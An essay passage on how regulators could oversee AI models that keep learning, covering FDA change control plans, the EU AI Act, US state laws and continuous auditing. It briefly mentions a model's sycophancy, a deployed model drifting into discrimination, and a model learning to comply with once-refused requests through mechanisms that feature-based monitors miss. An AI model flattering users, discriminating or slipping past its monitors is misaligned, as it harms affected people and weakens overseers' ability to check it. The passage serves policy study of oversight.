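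One published update illustrates the scale of change involved. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its plan allowed the maker to add a component that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, tested the new version against the original on the same 300 patients.

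The test allowed the new version to be at most 10 percentage points worse at detecting the disease or at ruling it out. The new version detected 44.6 percent of cases, up from 41.0, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6. Each gain is only three more correct results, so both may be due to chance. But the test was meant to rule out a serious decline, and it did so comfortably. The software goes back to the original model when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing.

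The FDA authorised the original version in 2024, and the paper on this single change appeared in July 2026. If a new checkpoint came out every five hours, repeated tests on the same 300 patients would soon favour versions that happened to do well on those patients.

### Could a general agent have such a plan?

Outside testing and regulation could probably follow a narrow language model as it changes. The developer of a code-completion model could list retraining on accepted and rejected suggestions as the only change, and set limits on security flaws and leaked passwords. The same approach might work for an agent that only handles refunds.

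A general agent is much harder to fit into a plan because its intended use is almost anything a person does on a computer. The developer can describe the training procedure exactly but can't say what the model will learn from it. In the FDA's example, a new ability was a by-product that required new approval, whereas an agent that learns from its work is trained to gain new abilities, and the developer may not know which ones to look for.

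The developer could instead list what must not change. The FDA similarly suggests that makers keep automatic updates within clear boundaries. An agent's plan might fix its permissions, its refusal rates on dangerous requests, and its maximum allowed scores on tests of hacking or biological skill.

With many such tests, a sound update will often fail one by bad luck. If there are 50 independent tests and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound updates, the chance that a sound update passes them all is

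$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

Reducing each test's error rate to 0.1 percent raises this to about 95 percent and takes only about twice as many cases per test. The amount of testing is therefore manageable, but it is harder to know what to put on the list. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan it wrote that month would probably have left sycophancy out.

Medical regulators face a milder form of this problem. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* examines an EU proposal to add change control plans to medical device law. The plans would cover only changes that a maker can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative AI devices. The paper adds that the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell static models. A change control plan for a general agent could still set a minimum standard that prevents known kinds of decline,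 but it couldn't serve as approval for whatever else the model learns.

### The EU's exception for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that provides such a system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, specifies that the assessment must have covered the change.

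Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This applies directly to feedback loops in which a recommender learns only about the videos it already recommends.

The AI Act doesn't say how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reports that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. It gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software may become slightly better or worse at judging applicants from some demographic groups. Whether that requires a new assessment depends largely on which changes the first one anticipated,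 so providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly.

An update can also cause harm outside the system that changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, one company's software gives surgical patients a risk score, and another company's alarm uses that score to set their level of monitoring. The first company recalibrates its score under an approved plan. The alarm then receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on and may go off too late, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that medical products built on a general-purpose model have the same weakness, because the model's developer can retrain it without any action by the hospital. A shared model that updated every few hours would expose thousands of products to this risk.

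The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The obligations for general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the regulation did not postpone them.

### General-purpose models under EU law

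Article 43(4) is of little use for general-purpose chatbots and agents. As Schnurr points out, these systems usually don't undergo an initial conformity assessment, so regulators have no approved baseline to compare later versions against. A company that turns one into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear who is responsible if an agent with access to a company's files starts ranking applicants when no one deployed it for that purpose.

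The Act has separate rules for models. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A model that its original developer keeps updating in small steps would therefore legally remain the same model, however much its behaviour changed.

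The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, does more to address accumulated change. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must report on each model's risks and update the report when further training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months. A single five-hour model update would rarely be material, so the six-month deadline would probably matter more, and a developer could produce about 876 checkpoints between reports.

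The Act exempts research and testing before release, but Schnurr notes that this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose model learns from live users would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that its newest checkpoint was still only a test.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A single small update would probably not count. The law doesn't specify whether small updates count cumulatively, so a developer could reasonably compare each checkpoint only with the previous one and miss slow drift that a comparison with the last reported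 version would reveal.

Other duties, such as reporting incidents, apply however often a model changes. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But these rules don't help with a decline that never produces an identifiable incident. *AEGIS* describes this gap in medicine, where the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy.

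Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who visits once a year can't examine every checkpoint that a fast-changing model has produced since the last visit. It is more realistic to audit the process, by checking whether the developer ran its release gate on those checkpoints and what it did when one failed.

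Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, doubts that rules aimed at developers will be enough. In his example, a developer carefully trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually teaches it to discriminate again. The agent may have had no way to foresee this, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model.

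His worry applies mainly to models that learn separately for each customer. A developer that trains one shared model on everyone's feedback still chooses the data, the reward and the release tests, so it keeps both the expertise and the control. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the existing rules for models and adding rules for organisations, AI systems, agents and cloud providers.

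Wilf-Townsend also argues that compute thresholds, which the EU and California use to decide which models to regulate, will become less reliable if models gain abilities while in use. This matters little for frontier models that exceed the threshold before release. California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The problem is more serious for smaller models, which might learn something dangerous with very little additional compute.

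### What continuous certification would take

Auditors would need ongoing access to the weights, the training data and the record of updates. They could then test a private copy of the model, which would keep their questions out of the deployed model's training data.

Outside testers still couldn't give every checkpoint a long evaluation. Suppose they take a copy every two weeks and need two weeks to test it. On average, they would report a lasting fault three weeks after it began, with one week passing before the next copy and two more during testing. By then the developer would have produced about 100 more checkpoints. A fault that lasted for only one checkpoint would have a 1 in 67 chance of being in a copy. Outside sampling can therefore detect slow drift, but the developer's own alarms have to catch sudden faults.

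The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes auditors will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal mechanisms after every update. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features produce refusals, a program could check those features instead of trying huge numbers of prompts, and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and there is no mature way to track a feature as training changes it. A model might also keep all 50 features and still learn, through another mechanism, to comply with requests it used to refuse.

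If customers have their own versions of the model, monitoring each one could also mean watching how individual people use it. Wilf-Townsend warns that this would raise serious privacy concerns.

### Frozen models change often too

The Initiative acknowledges that developers already update frozen models, but in separate steps. Those steps can be only a week apart, as two of OpenAI's releases were in September 2026. A two-week evaluation that began with the first release would have ended after the second. Developers also change the instructions and tools around a model without changing its weights, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

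Much of the legal difficulty therefore already exists. A company whose hiring software switches to a newer general-purpose model has to ask whether the change is substantial, just as it would if the old model had kept learning.

Update frequency still matters in practice. If every version needs a two-week test, a developer that releases a new version every week has to run two tests at once, while one that releases a new version every five hours has to run about 67. Separate releases also have names, so a customer can stay on a tested version and an investigator can find out which version caused an accident.

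A developer can also delay a separate release until testing is finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model learns continually, delaying every update would slow its learning. Regulators could allow only volunteers to use the changing model and require a tested, fixed version for everyone else. Outside evaluators would then have time to test the model that most people use.
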